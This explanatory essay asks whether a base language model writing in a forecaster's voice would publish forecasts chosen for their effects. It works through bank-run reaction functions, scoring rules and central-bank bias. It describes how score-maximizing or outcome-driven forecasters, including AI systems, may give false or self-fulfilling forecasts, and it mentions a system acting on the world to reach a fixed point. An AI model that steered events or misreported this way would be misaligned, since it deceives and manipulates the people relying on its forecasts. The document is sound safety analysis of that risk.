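# Whether a base model simulating an influence-aware forecaster issues influence-optimized forecasts

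## Forecasts that change events, and models that write in a forecaster's voice

A forecast can change the event it is about. A published warning that a bank may fail can lead depositors to withdraw their money, and the withdrawals can make the bank fail. Economists and sociologists have worried about this since at least the 1920s, almost always with a human forecaster in mind. Language models now write forecasts too. A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next piece of text, so its forecast is first of all a guess at what some author would have written. People disagree about whether such forecasts can steer events the way a calculating human forecaster's could.

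### Training and sampling

Developers train a base model on a fixed collection of text that includes books, news articles, computer code and web forum conversations. A program cuts the text into tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every position in a document, the model receives the tokens so far and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. The sentence "The answer is a question", an example from *Simulators* (janus, 2022), gives the model four predictions to make. Given "The", the right continuation is "answer"; given "The answer", it is "is"; and so on. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next, so a probability of 0.5 results in a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 results in a penalty of 4.6. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average penalty.

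During training, the model's predictions don't change the text it learns from. A wrong guess at the second token doesn't change the third, because the model predicts the third from the words the author wrote. The model also generates no text that anybody reads at this stage.

Generation comes afterwards. A user supplies an opening stretch of text, the prompt, and the model computes probabilities for the next token. A program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the prompt and runs the model again on the longer text. Repeating this a few hundred times produces a page. (Assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT start out as base models and then go through further training, which gives them a steady character and a habit of answering. A base model has neither.)

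It follows that a user can't directly ask a base model for a forecast. If a user types "Will the bank fail this month?", the model continues with text that would plausibly come next, which might be an answer, another question from the same questionnaire, or the next paragraph of a news story. Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten retells the case of a user who asked an early model a question and got a dumb answer, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer it and got a smart one. The second prompt called for text with a clever speaker in it, rather than an ordinary piece of text about the question. This is only one anecdote, but it fits how base models are trained.

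*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes prompting as conditioning, in the probability-theory sense, on the prompt having appeared somewhere in the world. The model then predicts what would most likely follow. A user who wants a forecast therefore writes the start of a document that would contain one, such as a financial bulletin with a masthead, a date, an analyst's name, and the words "We put the chance of failure this month at". The model fills in the number.

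### The model and the author it depicts

The number in that bulletin is given in the analyst's voice. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) includes a short story, completed by a base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which a man named David gives a former colleague a lukewarm reference because he wants the same job himself. To continue such a story well, the model has to represent the wishes and beliefs of David and of the story's implied author, but it does not have to want the job. Marks and colleagues think it makes sense to talk about the goals of characters in a generated text, but find it much more doubtful to talk about the goals of the model that generates it. Below, "the simulated forecaster" means the author or character whose forecast the model's text continues.

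Usually the prompt leaves open who exactly is writing. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, put this in a formula. Let c be the text so far, u the next utterance, and z everything unstated about the author, such as beliefs, mood and aims. Then the distribution of human continuations is

p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz,

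that is, an average over possible authors, each weighted by how likely that author is given the text so far. With enough representative data and training, a base model's probabilities approach this mixture.

Suppose the bulletin's opening makes the writer twice as likely to be a sober bank supervisor, who would write "5 percent", as an alarmist, who would write "60 percent". A well-fitted model then assigns probability 2/3 to the first text and 1/3 to the second. Sampling produces one of these two figures, never their weighted average of about 23 percent. The "5 percent" is the written forecast, stated in the simulated forecaster's voice. The 2/3 is a model probability, which the model assigns to a piece of text and which a programmer can read off directly. It measures how likely the text is and does not directly measure the bank's risk.

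Kang and colleagues compared seven base models with their instruction-tuned versions, which had been trained further to follow instructions, on five collections of conversation. Human replies were roughly as predictable to the base models as the models' own samples. For the instruction-tuned versions, human text was much less predictable than their own output, which was highly predictable. This supports the mixture picture for base models in particular, though the test covered turns of dialogue and not forecasts, and the largest model had 24 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Kang and colleagues also note that base models sometimes wander off the subject or lose track of a speaker's state of mind in long texts, so a simulated forecaster may not remain the same person throughout a long forecast.

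### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts

The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948. The handbook chapter *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) recounts that he meant a false belief about a situation that provokes new behaviour, which then makes the belief true. He illustrated the idea with an invented run on a bank with fairly liquid assets. A rumour of insolvency spreads, enough depositors believe it, and the bank is insolvent by the end of the day.

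Forecasts can also defeat themselves. If a navigation service reports that a road is clear, drivers switch to it and fill it up. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) attributes the difference between self-defeating and self-fulfilling forecasts to how people respond when they expect others to act in a certain way. Drivers avoid roads they expect others to take, so an announcement that shifts everyone's expectations makes the predicted traffic less likely. Such an announcement makes a predicted bank run more likely, because depositors who expect others to withdraw their money try to do the same before it runs out.

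A forecast can change events without a large audience, as long as somebody acts on it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank whose own model rates a customer as likely to default. The bank therefore charges the customer a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

### The bank case

The running example is adapted, with simpler numbers, from *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023). In the original, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers consult the prediction before deciding whether to withdraw their money.

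A forecaster publishes a probability p that a certain bank fails this month. If the forecaster publishes nothing, the chance of failure is 0.10. If the forecaster does publish, the chance depends on p, and the rule that gives it is the reaction function f(p): the chance that the event happens once p is out and people have read it. A forecast of 0.3 or lower calms the depositors, and f(p) = 0.05. A forecast of 0.7 or higher starts a run, and f(p) = 0.95. Between these two values f rises in a straight line:

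f(p) = 0.05 + 2.25 (p − 0.3).

| Published forecast p | Chance of failure f(p) |
| --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 0.40 | 0.275 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.725 |
| 0.70 | 0.95 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 |

In the second row, the chance of failure is 0.10 if the forecaster publishes nothing. But publishing 0.10 reassures depositors and lowers the chance to 0.05, so the published forecast is wrong.

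A forecast that is still correct after publication satisfies f(p) = p. Such a value is a fixed point of f, and the literature also calls it self-fulfilling. The bank case has three. f is always 0.05 on the low stretch and always 0.95 on the high stretch, so p = 0.05 and p = 0.95 are fixed points. In the middle, setting p = 0.05 + 2.25 (p − 0.3) gives 1.25p = 0.625, hence p = 0.5. This use of "self-fulfilling" is a bit wider than Merton's, because it includes fixed points close to the undisturbed chance, such as 0.05. A forecast of 0.95 fits Merton's full sense, since it was badly wrong about the undisturbed bank and came true only because people believed it.

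The middle fixed point, 0.5, is unstable. If the forecaster publishes 0.45 instead, the real chance becomes about 0.39. If the forecaster then publishes that and keeps correcting, the forecasts fall to 0.25 and then to 0.05, where they stay. Starting from 0.55, they rise through 0.61 and 0.75 to 0.95.

Three fixed points can exist because the depositors overreact. In the middle range, each extra percentage point in the forecast adds 2.25 points to the danger. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a continuous reaction function whose slope is always below 1 has exactly one fixed point. With calmer depositors, say f(p) = 0.08 + 0.2p, the only correct public forecast would be 0.10. Real depositors may well be calmer, or have less effect on whether a bank fails. In the United States before and during the Great Depression, runs typically ended in failure only at banks whose finances were already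 weak, so a curve that climbs to 0.95 suits a fragile bank better than a sound one.

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with authority and reach would disturb the economy and so invalidate itself. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, proved that public forecasts of market prices can be correct, and Herbert Simon proved the same for election forecasts in a paper that year. Both proofs require that the reaction function is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps, and that the outcome stays within bounds. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, explain the proof with a square that has the forecast along the bottom, the outcome up the side, and a diagonal on which the two are equal. Any unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge has to touch the diagonal. The bank's curve starts above the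 diagonal, at f(0) = 0.05, and ends below it, at f(1) = 0.95, so it must cross at a forecast that matches the outcome.

If the curve can jump, a correct forecast is no longer guaranteed to exist. Suppose a regulator rescues the bank whenever the forecast probability of failure is at least 0.5, and otherwise does nothing. If the bank's chance of failure is 0.05 with a rescue and 0.95 without one, no single forecast is correct.

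The proof also doesn't show how a forecaster can find a fixed point. Palacio-Vera observes that the forecaster would have to know the whole reaction function, including how far the public will believe the announcement. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) removes much of this difficulty. It shows that a forecaster who can randomize between forecasts and observe many outcomes can efficiently learn to publish forecasts that match events on average, even where the reaction function jumps. This result is much more useful for thousands of similar loans or patients than for one bank in one month.

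Correctness also doesn't determine which number to publish. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, gives the example of a startup whose chance of success becomes 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 if an AI system announces that figure, and argues that choosing among such answers is already a decision about the founder's future. In the bank example, 0.05 and 0.95 are equally accurate once published, but the bank almost certainly survives if the forecast is 0.05 and almost certainly fails if it is 0.95.

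### The question and two answers

Suppose a base model writes the bulletin. The prompt introduces an analyst who knows that depositors read the column and act on it, the model continues in the analyst's voice, and the publisher prints the number. The analyst is an influence-aware forecaster, one who takes into account that publishing a forecast changes the chance of the event. Some influence-aware forecasters might also choose one number over another because of what publishing it brings about, and that number would be an influence-optimized forecast. The question is whether a base model that simulates an influence-aware forecaster issues influence-optimized forecasts.

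One answer, the simulator reply, draws on *Simulators*. It is that the model only predicts what an influence-aware forecaster would say, so any steering of events is done by the character in the text rather than the model.

The opposing answer, the same-output argument, is that it makes no difference whether the forecaster is simulated, because a forecast's effects depend on its content and its readers. Depositors who see "95 percent" in the bulletin will queue for their money whether a human analyst chose the figure or a model wrote it in an analyst's voice.

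## Knowing about one's influence and choosing a forecast for its influence

An analyst who knows that depositors will act on the column must still choose whether to correct for the effect, describe it to readers, try to sidestep it, or use it to push the bank one way or the other. Only an analyst who uses it issues an influence-optimized forecast. A model that simulates an influence-aware forecaster could therefore be simulating any of these kinds of analyst.

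### Six forecasters and one bank

Suppose six forecasters consider the bank from the running example. All six know that its chance of failure is 0.10 if nobody publishes a forecast, and all except the unaware forecaster also know the reaction function. They differ in how they choose their forecasts.

| Forecaster | How the forecaster picks the number | Published forecast | Chance of failure afterwards |
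| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unaware | Estimates the chance without thinking about readers | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Counterfactual | Estimates the chance if nobody reads the forecast, and labels it that way | 0.10, "if nobody reads this" | 0.05, if readers ignore the label |
| Fixed-point | Looks for any number that is still correct after publication | 0.05, 0.50 or 0.95 | Same as the forecast |
| Score-maximizing | Looks for the best expected accuracy score, counting the forecast's own effect | 0.05 or 0.95 | Same as the forecast |
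| Outcome-driven | Looks for the number that brings about a result the forecaster wants | 0.05 to save the bank, 0.95 to sink it | Same as the forecast |
| Conditional | States how the chance depends on publication and on what readers do | 0.10 unpublished, 0.05 if readers stay calm, 0.95 if they run | Depends on how readers take it |

The unaware and the counterfactual forecaster print the same figure. The unaware forecaster is predicting what the bank will do this month, and publishing the figure makes that prediction wrong. The counterfactual forecaster is correctly predicting what the bank would do if nobody read the column, but people do read it, so nobody can check the prediction by waiting to see what the bank does.

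A label doesn't stop a forecast from having effects, either. In the summer of 2014, a widely noticed projection put Ebola cases at up to 1.4 million by early 2015. It assumed no further intervention, and the real number turned out far lower. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)* quotes a later account that credits the projection with helping to trigger the international response.

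The fixed-point forecaster is roughly the pollster in Herbert Simon's 1954 paper, who privately adjusts the poll result for the effect that publishing it will have on voters. Simon proved that a correct forecast exists and that at least one leaves the winner unchanged, though others may change the winner. In the bank example, 0.05 is a forecast of the first kind and 0.95 is one of the second. A fixed-point forecaster has no preference between them and publishes whichever its search reaches. Repeated correction reaches 0.05 if it starts from the undisturbed estimate of 0.10, and 0.95 if it starts from a rumour that puts the danger at 0.60. The bank's fate therefore depends on the forecaster's starting estimate, and nobody has chosen the outcome.

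An outcome-driven forecaster who wants to save the bank could calm the depositors equally well with any forecast up to 0.3. They have a reason to choose 0.05 because it will also be accurate, which preserves their credibility. Their motive is then hard to detect, because a forecaster who only wants to be right would also publish 0.05 and have the same track record.

The conditional forecaster avoids the choice by giving a separate forecast for each scenario instead of a single number. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, cite the example of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which projects temperatures separately for several pollution scenarios. A conditional forecast can be correct even when no single number would be. In the earlier example, where the regulator rescues the bank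 if the forecast is 0.5 or more, "0.05 with a rescue, 0.95 without one" is correct whatever the regulator does.

This works if the forecast affects the event only through the variable the forecaster conditions on, and no hidden cause affects both that variable and the event. For a bank run, the forecaster would condition on whether depositors run. If the column also leads other banks to cut off credit, the chance of failure without a run again depends on what the column forecasts. Boeken and colleagues prove that for someone who knows only which variables affect which, these conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. If they don't hold, some of the cases consistent with that knowledge have no correct conditional forecast.

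Five of the six forecasters know that they have influence, but only the outcome-driven and score-maximizing forecasters choose a number because of the effects of publishing it. The score-maximizing forecaster is the less obvious case, because this person wants only a good score for accuracy.

### What an accuracy score rewards

A scoring rule grades a forecast by comparing it with what happened. Let q be the probability a forecaster believes an event has, p the probability they report, and S(p, q) their expected score. The rule is proper if S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) for every p, so that no report has a higher expected score than the honest one. It is strictly proper if every dishonest report has a lower expected score.

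The squared-error score, also called the Brier score, is a common example. The forecaster loses (1 − p)² if the bank fails and p² if it survives, and a lower loss is better. The expected loss is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term on the right is the penalty for reporting something other than q. The second measures how unpredictable the event is and remains even for an honest forecaster. If q is fixed, the forecaster can shrink only the first term, and minimizes it by setting p = q. The logarithmic penalty that developers use to train base models is also strictly proper.

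This reasoning assumes that the forecaster can't change q. McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in a 1956 paper on scoring rules, as Boeken and colleagues point out, and most later work has kept it. In the bank case, q is f(p), so the forecaster can reduce the second term too, by making the event more predictable.

At p = 0.05 the report is accurate and the expected loss is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. At p = 0.95 the expected loss is 0.95 × 0.05, also 0.0475. Every other report has a higher expected loss, because f(p) stays between 0.05 and 0.95 and the second term is smallest at the ends of that range. So a forecaster who cares only about accuracy has no reason to prefer a sound bank to a failed one.

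The tie comes from the round numbers in the example. If a panic made failure 97 percent likely instead of 95 percent, the alarming fixed point would be 0.97, with an expected loss of 0.0291. The score-maximizing forecaster would then publish 0.97 and bring down the bank, because a bank in a panic is slightly easier to predict than a calm one. It would do this without any wish to harm the bank. The middle fixed point has an expected loss of 0.25, so this forecaster never chooses it. Oesterheld and colleagues prove more generally that, for yes-or-no events under any strictly proper scoring rule, the best-scoring fixed point is always the highest or the lowest.

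In the bank case the score-maximizing forecaster at least tells the truth. This is because f is flat around 0.05 and around 0.95, so a small change in the report there doesn't change the danger. Suppose instead that depositors respond mildly but steadily:

f(p) = 0.2 + 0.4p.

The only fixed point is 1/3, and an honest report of 1/3 has an expected loss of 1/3 × 2/3 = 0.222. If the forecaster instead reports 0, declaring failure impossible, the real chance of failure falls to 0.2 and the expected loss is 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.20. For any report p, putting f(p) into the loss formula gives 0.2 + 0.2p², which is lowest at p = 0. Compared with the honest report, the false one adds 0.04 to the expected loss through inaccuracy but subtracts about 0.062 by making the outcome more predictable.

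A little calculus shows when this happens. Under the squared-error score, a best report between 0 and 1 must satisfy

p − f(p) = f′(p)(p − ½),

where f′(p) is the slope of the reaction function at p. An honest report makes the left side zero. It can therefore be the best one only where the slope is zero, as on the bank's two flat stretches, or where p is exactly one half. The formula also limits the damage, since the error can't be more than half the slope. With a slope of 0.4 the limit is 0.2, and the forecaster who reports 0 when the truth is 0.2 reaches it. So a forecaster whose readers barely react has little to gain from a false report.

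The false report is too extreme when a forecast pushes the event in its own direction, and too close to 50% when the forecast defeats itself. For example, if warnings reduce a danger so that f(p) = 0.3 − 0.4p, the honest fixed point is about 0.21. The best-scoring report is about 0.28, an exaggerated warning that lowers the real chance to about 0.19.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that such cases are typical. For every strictly proper scoring rule, they construct a reaction function with slope below 1 whose single fixed point is not the best report. They also prove that, for smooth reaction functions drawn at random from a broad family, the best report is with probability 1 not a fixed point strictly between the extremes. In their simulation with five possible outcomes and 948 randomly generated linear reaction functions, the best-scoring report differed from the probabilities it produced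 by an average of 0.10 in straight-line distance. Real audiences don't behave like random matrices, so the simulation shows only that the errors can be large without a specially constructed example.

A better scoring rule helps only in part. For yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues construct proper rules that make the best report as close to honest as one likes, provided there is a limit on how steeply readers react to the forecast. But under these rules the stakes vary enormously with the forecast, which they compare to paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 and a few cents for accuracy near 1/2. They prove that any rule that achieves this near-honesty has the same drawback. No such rule exists for events with three or more possible outcomes.

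Even the exponential rule they construct doesn't leave a forecaster neutral between fixed points. In the bank case, a forecaster who states the chance of failure gets a far better score at 0.95 than at 0.05, and so would rather predict failure. A forecaster who states the chance of survival would rather predict survival.

Conditional forecasts have a related weakness, because the forecaster can influence which condition comes about. Suppose a bank has a 0.30 chance of failing with a rescue and a 0.95 chance without one, and the regulator takes whichever option has the lower stated chance. If the forecaster states both numbers honestly, the regulator rescues the bank, and the expected loss is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. A dishonest forecaster can keep the 0.95 but claim that the chance of failure with a rescue is 0.99. The regulator then stays out, and the expected loss falls to 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475.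 The false 0.99 is never tested because there is no rescue. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scoring rules generally fail to secure correct conditional forecasts for this kind of audience, even when a correct forecast exists.

### Matching a belief while holding the influence fixed

The score-maximizing forecaster compares reports together with the world each would produce. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, analyse a forecaster that instead takes its current belief about the event as given and chooses the report with the highest expected score under that belief. Since the scoring rule is strictly proper, that report is the belief itself. If publishing the report changes the belief, the forecaster updates and chooses again.

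With f(p) = 0.2 + 0.4p, a forecaster who starts at 0 sees that the chance is 0.2 and revises the forecast to 0.2. That raises the chance to 0.28. Further revisions to match the chance raise it to 0.312 and then to about 0.325, and the forecasts converge to 1/3. The score-maximizing forecaster, who knows the same reaction function and uses the same scoring rule, forecasts 0 and does not revise.

The two forecasters use different parts of the derivative. A slight increase in p changes the expected loss in two ways. It makes the report fit the belief better or worse, and it makes the event itself more or less predictable. At p = 1/3, the first effect is zero because the report matches the belief exactly. The second is positive, at 0.4 × 1/3, or about 0.13, so the score-maximizing forecaster keeps lowering p. The modest forecaster leaves the second effect out of its calculation.

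Machine-learning software can leave out the forecast's influence with a command called a stop-gradient, which makes the program treat a quantity as constant when working out which way to adjust, even though the quantity changes. Treutlein and Hudson also describe the process as a game between two players, which could be two parts of one system. One chooses the report p to score well against the belief q, and the other sets q to f(p). They prove that the game settles only at fixed points, where f(p) = p. It can settle at any of them, so in the bank case such a forecaster could still end up at 0.95, though not because a failed bank scores better.

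Treutlein and Hudson suggest that training on historical data could produce a system of this modest type. Because predictions can't change past events, the system could learn to match its predictions to its model of the world without learning to choose them for their effects. Their argument is about a system whose output is the forecast. A base model predicts text, so even if its predictions match its model of the world perfectly, the text it predicts may come from an author who chooses forecasts to maximize a score or bring about an outcome.

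They give several warnings even about the simpler case. A system can behave well on its training examples and pursue some other objective on new questions. A system looking for a fixed point might also act on the world to make one easier to find. The result also depends on the training procedure. If a developer publishes many different forecasts, records the score each one earns, and reinforces the high scorers, the procedure again rewards influence, even though the scoring rule and the events are the same.

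### Which kinds of forecaster people are

A base model learns to forecast from human writing, so it matters whether the forecasters who wrote it only knew that their forecasts had influence or also chose them for that influence. Economists have studied this question mostly at central banks, which publish forecasts of the inflation they are trying to control.

The clearest sign of outcome-driven forecasting comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates in the United States. All its members submit forecasts, but only some of them vote at any given time. Tillmann (2011), in *Strategic forecasting on the FOMC*, found that non-voting members who wanted higher interest rates forecast more inflation than the consensus, while those who wanted lower rates forecast less. This fits with non-voters using their forecasts to argue for their preferred policy.

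Sincere belief could explain part of this, because people who expect high inflation will want higher interest rates even if they aren't being strategic. It could account for the finding in Schultefrankenfeld (2017), *Appropriate Monetary Policy and Forecast Disagreement at the FOMC*, that members who voted for a higher rate than the majority also forecast higher inflation and lower unemployment. But sincere belief should link forecasts to policy views in voters and non-voters alike, and Tillmann found a systematic difference between them. Rülke and Tillmann (2010), in *Do FOMC Members Herd?*, also found that members deliberately scatter their inflation forecasts away from the consensus, and that non-voters do so more. They found no herding in the forecasts of growth and unemployment.

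Other central banks show a bias towards their inflation targets. *The Bias of the ECB Inflation Projections* (Granziera, Jalasjoki and Paloviita, 2024) finds that the European Central Bank tends to forecast too little inflation when current inflation is above roughly 1.8 percent. The bank expects inflation to return to target sooner than it does, and neither its forecasting models nor its assumptions about oil prices and interest rates fully account for this. Granziera and colleagues think the bank may be managing expectations, since firms and workers who believe that inflation will fall may set prices and wages accordingly. *Central Bank Strategic Forecasting* finds patterns consistent with deliberate misreporting in the forecasts of the central banks of Brazil, Canada, England, Iceland, New Zealand and Sweden.

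Overconfidence is one of two other explanations that fit a bias towards the target. *A snapshot of Central Bank (two-year) forecasting* points out that a central bank normally sets policy to reach its target within two years, so its two-year forecast should be close to the target if it believes in its own policy. The paper attributes part of the forecast error at the Bank of England, the European Central Bank and the Federal Reserve to an unwarranted belief that households and firms had firmly anchored expectations.

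The other explanation is that the forecasters are maximizing their score. In *Forecasting with Feedback*, Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu (2024) model a forecaster who minimizes squared error and has no preference about inflation itself. A policy-maker reads the forecast and pushes inflation towards the target, but the forecaster doesn't know exactly how hard the policy-maker will push.

For example, suppose inflation is heading for 4 percent, the target is 2 percent, and the policy-maker takes the forecast at face value. If the policy-maker always removes half of the gap between the forecast and the target, the best forecast is 3.33 percent, because the policy-maker then lowers inflation by 0.67 points, to 3.33 percent. Now suppose that the fraction is a half only on average, and varies with a standard deviation of one half. A higher forecast still provokes a stronger response, but it also makes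 the response less predictable, which adds to the expected squared error. The best forecast under Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu's formula is now 3.2 percent, after which inflation averages 3.4 percent. This forecast is too low by 0.2 points on average, but the policy response varies less than it would after the unbiased forecast of 3.33. Leaving aside random shocks, the expected squared error is 0.40, compared with 0.44 for the unbiased forecast.

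This forecaster moves its forecast towards the target because the forecast affects policy. The forecast is influence-optimized, although the forecaster has no view on whether inflation should be high or low. In this model, the bias disappears when the policy-maker's response is fully predictable, so awareness of influence isn't enough to cause the bias.

Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu apply the model to the Green Book, the forecasts that Federal Reserve staff prepare for the committee. In ten-year moving averages, the staff's forecasts of inflation a year ahead were too high for some long periods and too low for others. From the mid-1980s to the early 1990s, a forecast one percentage point higher went with inflation about one percentage point higher. By the mid-2000s this relationship had turned negative, and after that it was close to zero.

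Earlier economists attributed such patterns to irrationality, or to staff minding errors in one direction more than in the other. The feedback model can produce them even when the staff are rational and mind errors in both directions equally. In the model, forecasts are too low when inflation is heading above the target and too high when it is heading below, so the bias changes sign with economic conditions. Forecasts and outcomes can also be negatively related, if the policy-maker removes nearly the whole gap on average and interprets the forecasts correctly.

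Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu's model fits the pattern, but they don't claim that it's the only explanation, and they haven't estimated it on Federal Reserve data. Many economists also treat the Green Book's forecasts as conditional, because the staff begin from an assumed path for interest rates. Conditional forecasts wouldn't anticipate the committee's reaction at all. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu reply that the staff choose that path with the state of the economy in mind and then adjust the figures by judgement, so the forecasts may still reflect expectations about policy.

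In countries with inflation targets, Charemza and Ladley (2016), in *Central banks' forecasts and their bias*, found signs of bias towards the target in forecasts prepared for the committees that set policy, but no clear evidence of it in other inflation forecasts. So a general human tendency to expect inflation to return to normal probably doesn't fully explain the bias. It is still hard to separate strategy from a central bank's sincere faith in its own policy. Taken together, the evidence makes it likely that some official forecasters choose numbers partly for their effects, but it doesn't show how many do, or how often they do it to improve their score rather than the economy.

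Evidence about election forecasters is thinner. Gelman, Hullman and colleagues (2020), in *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts*, argue that incentives may shape forecasts, especially how much uncertainty a forecaster admits to. *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020) discusses experiments by Westwood, Messing and Lelkes in which forecasts stated as a chance of winning made people more certain of the result and lowered turnout. These experiments seem to show that such forecasts can influence voters, but not whether any forecaster has chosen a number in order to influence them.

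Disreputable sources do sometimes deliberately choose a figure for its influence. In July 2017 an unknown firm called Delphi Analytica published a poll that showed the musician Kid Rock leading Senator Debbie Stabenow of Michigan by 30 percent to 26. On PredictIt, a site where people bet on politics, the price of a bet on Stabenow fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 before recovering to 70. *Real-Life Examples* recounts that the political scientist Michael McDonald had screenshots of a chat in which a PredictIt user claimed to have started the firm. McDonald thought the people behind it wanted mainly to fool the press and secondarily to move the betting. The firm denied that it was created to move markets.

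A base model trained on text by all of these people has to predict the careful pollster as well as the fake one. The number alone often does little to distinguish them. Suppose that three quarters of the analysts who write bank columns are fixed-point forecasters who start from the undisturbed estimate, and one quarter want to save the bank. All of them print 0.05. A reader who sees that figure should still put the chance of a bank-saver at one quarter, and a base model can predict the figure perfectly without identifying which kind of analyst wrote the column. With the milder reaction function, the fixed-point analyst writes 1/3 and the bank-saver writes 0, so the model's forecast depends on which kind of analyst it infers from the prompt.

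## How a base model comes to write as an influence-aware forecaster

When a base model continues a bank bulletin, the possible authors it draws on include influence-aware analysts. Some ordinary ways of asking for a better forecast give these analysts more weight.

### A sum over possible authors

For a forecast, Kang and colleagues' average over possible authors becomes a sum. The chance that a well-fitted base model continues the prompt c with the number n is

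P(n | c) = Σₐ w(a | c) × P(n | a, c).

Here w(a | c) is the weight on one kind of author, a, given the prompt c, and P(n | a, c) is the chance that such an author writes n next. By Bayes' rule, each weight is proportional to how common such authors are in the training text, multiplied by how likely they are to write c. If one kind of author is ten times as likely as another to write a certain sentence, adding that sentence to the prompt multiplies the odds in favor of the first kind by ten.

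Take four analysts from the bank case: the unaware one, the fixed-point one and two outcome-driven ones. One of the outcome-driven analysts wants to save the bank, and the other has sold its shares short, a bet that pays if the price falls. Suppose the prompt begins with only a masthead and a date, and then gains the sentence "After last month's column, depositors at two other banks withdrew their money." With invented numbers, the weights change like this:

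| Analyst | Printed forecast | Weight after the plain opening | Chance of writing the added sentence | Weight after the added sentence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unaware | 0.10 | 80% | 1% | 27% |
| Fixed-point | 0.05 | 12% | 10% | 40% |
| Wants to save the bank | 0.05 | 6% | 10% | 20% |
| Short seller | 0.95 | 2% | 20% | 13% |

The added sentence is about other banks and contains no information about this bank's finances. Adding it still raises the chance that the model prints 0.95 from 2 to 13 percent, and the combined weight on the two outcome-driven analysts from 8 to 33 percent.

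Ryan Greenblatt argues in *Two problems with 'Simulators' as a frame* that a model presumably can't represent every possible author separately, and that its predictions reflect uncertainty over all the writers and publications that could have produced the prompt. His example is a news item that opens with the politician John McCain tending bar at a seedy nightclub. From a few quick samples, Greenblatt judged that the OpenAI model code-davinci-002 assigned about a 90 percent probability to the item coming from the satirical newspaper The Onion. The model presumably couldn't identify which of the paper's writers was responsible.

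The model's weights on possible authors keep changing as it writes, because its own words are also evidence about the author. If a sampled sentence shows the analyst worrying about alarming depositors, the unaware analyst loses most of their weight before any number appears. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) measured a similar shift on text that a model had written in a role. Under a prompt that didn't mention the role, the model's surprisal on the first 20 tokens was two to three times as high as under the matching prompt. The gap then narrowed steadily over the next 60 tokens, as expected if the model was moving weight from its usual Assistant character to the role. A base model has no usual character to move away from, so its weights may well shift faster.

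Naming a source in the prompt also has a measurable but limited effect. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model mostly on documents that began with the address of their source website. The model answered 60.9 percent of a set of common-sense questions correctly when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site, and 53.6 percent when it began with that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. A model trained without these addresses gained almost no accuracy from ones chosen to suit the task, although Wikipedia's address did make its text less toxic. Putting a publication's name at the top of a prompt may therefore change how a simulated analyst sounds without making its forecasts much better.

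### What makes an influence-aware author more likely

A large readership is one sign that an analyst is aware of their influence. An analyst who writes for forty subscribers has little reason to wonder how they will react, while a columnist whose warnings have caused a bank run can hardly avoid the question. Readership mostly separates aware analysts from unaware ones. It does little to show which aware analysts choose their forecasts for their effects, since a conscientious bank supervisor and a short seller can both have a large audience.

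Giving the forecaster a stake in the outcome does more to raise the weight the model puts on influence-optimizing authors. For example, non-voting members of the Federal Reserve's committee tended to publish inflation forecasts that supported the interest rates they wanted. A base model trained on enough text of this kind should reproduce the bias when the prompt puts the forecaster in a similar position, because this helps it predict the next number. The same should happen if the prompt introduces the analyst as an adviser to a fund that has bet against the bank.

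Users often ask for exceptional skill, which can make the base model more likely to simulate an influence-aware author in two ways. First, an outstanding analyst of fragile banks would know that depositors read the column, so an unaware analyst becomes a less likely author. Second, the request makes an AI author more likely. Hubinger and colleagues note that an exceptionally strong chess game in 1990 was most likely played by exceptional humans, but by 2022 a sufficiently strong game almost certainly came from a computer. As AI improves at other kinds of work, requests for unusually good work will more often imply an AI author. The growing share of AI-written text on the internet will also make AI authors more likely, even when the prompt asks for nothing special.

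Hubinger and colleagues' example of a model inferring an AI author is now mainly of historical interest. They had text-davinci-002, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, write a bland article called "The future of AI" and then complete the words "This article was written by". The completion was "an AI writer". When they put the same words between the title and the article, the completion was "Sophia". The difference suggests that the model had inferred an AI author from the text it had written.

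Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge other explanations. OpenAI had trained this model further to follow instructions, so it wasn't a pure base model and may have learned to describe itself as an AI. AI-written articles may also be more likely to end with a line naming the author, whatever the article sounds like. When Hubinger and colleagues repeated the test later, they got different text.

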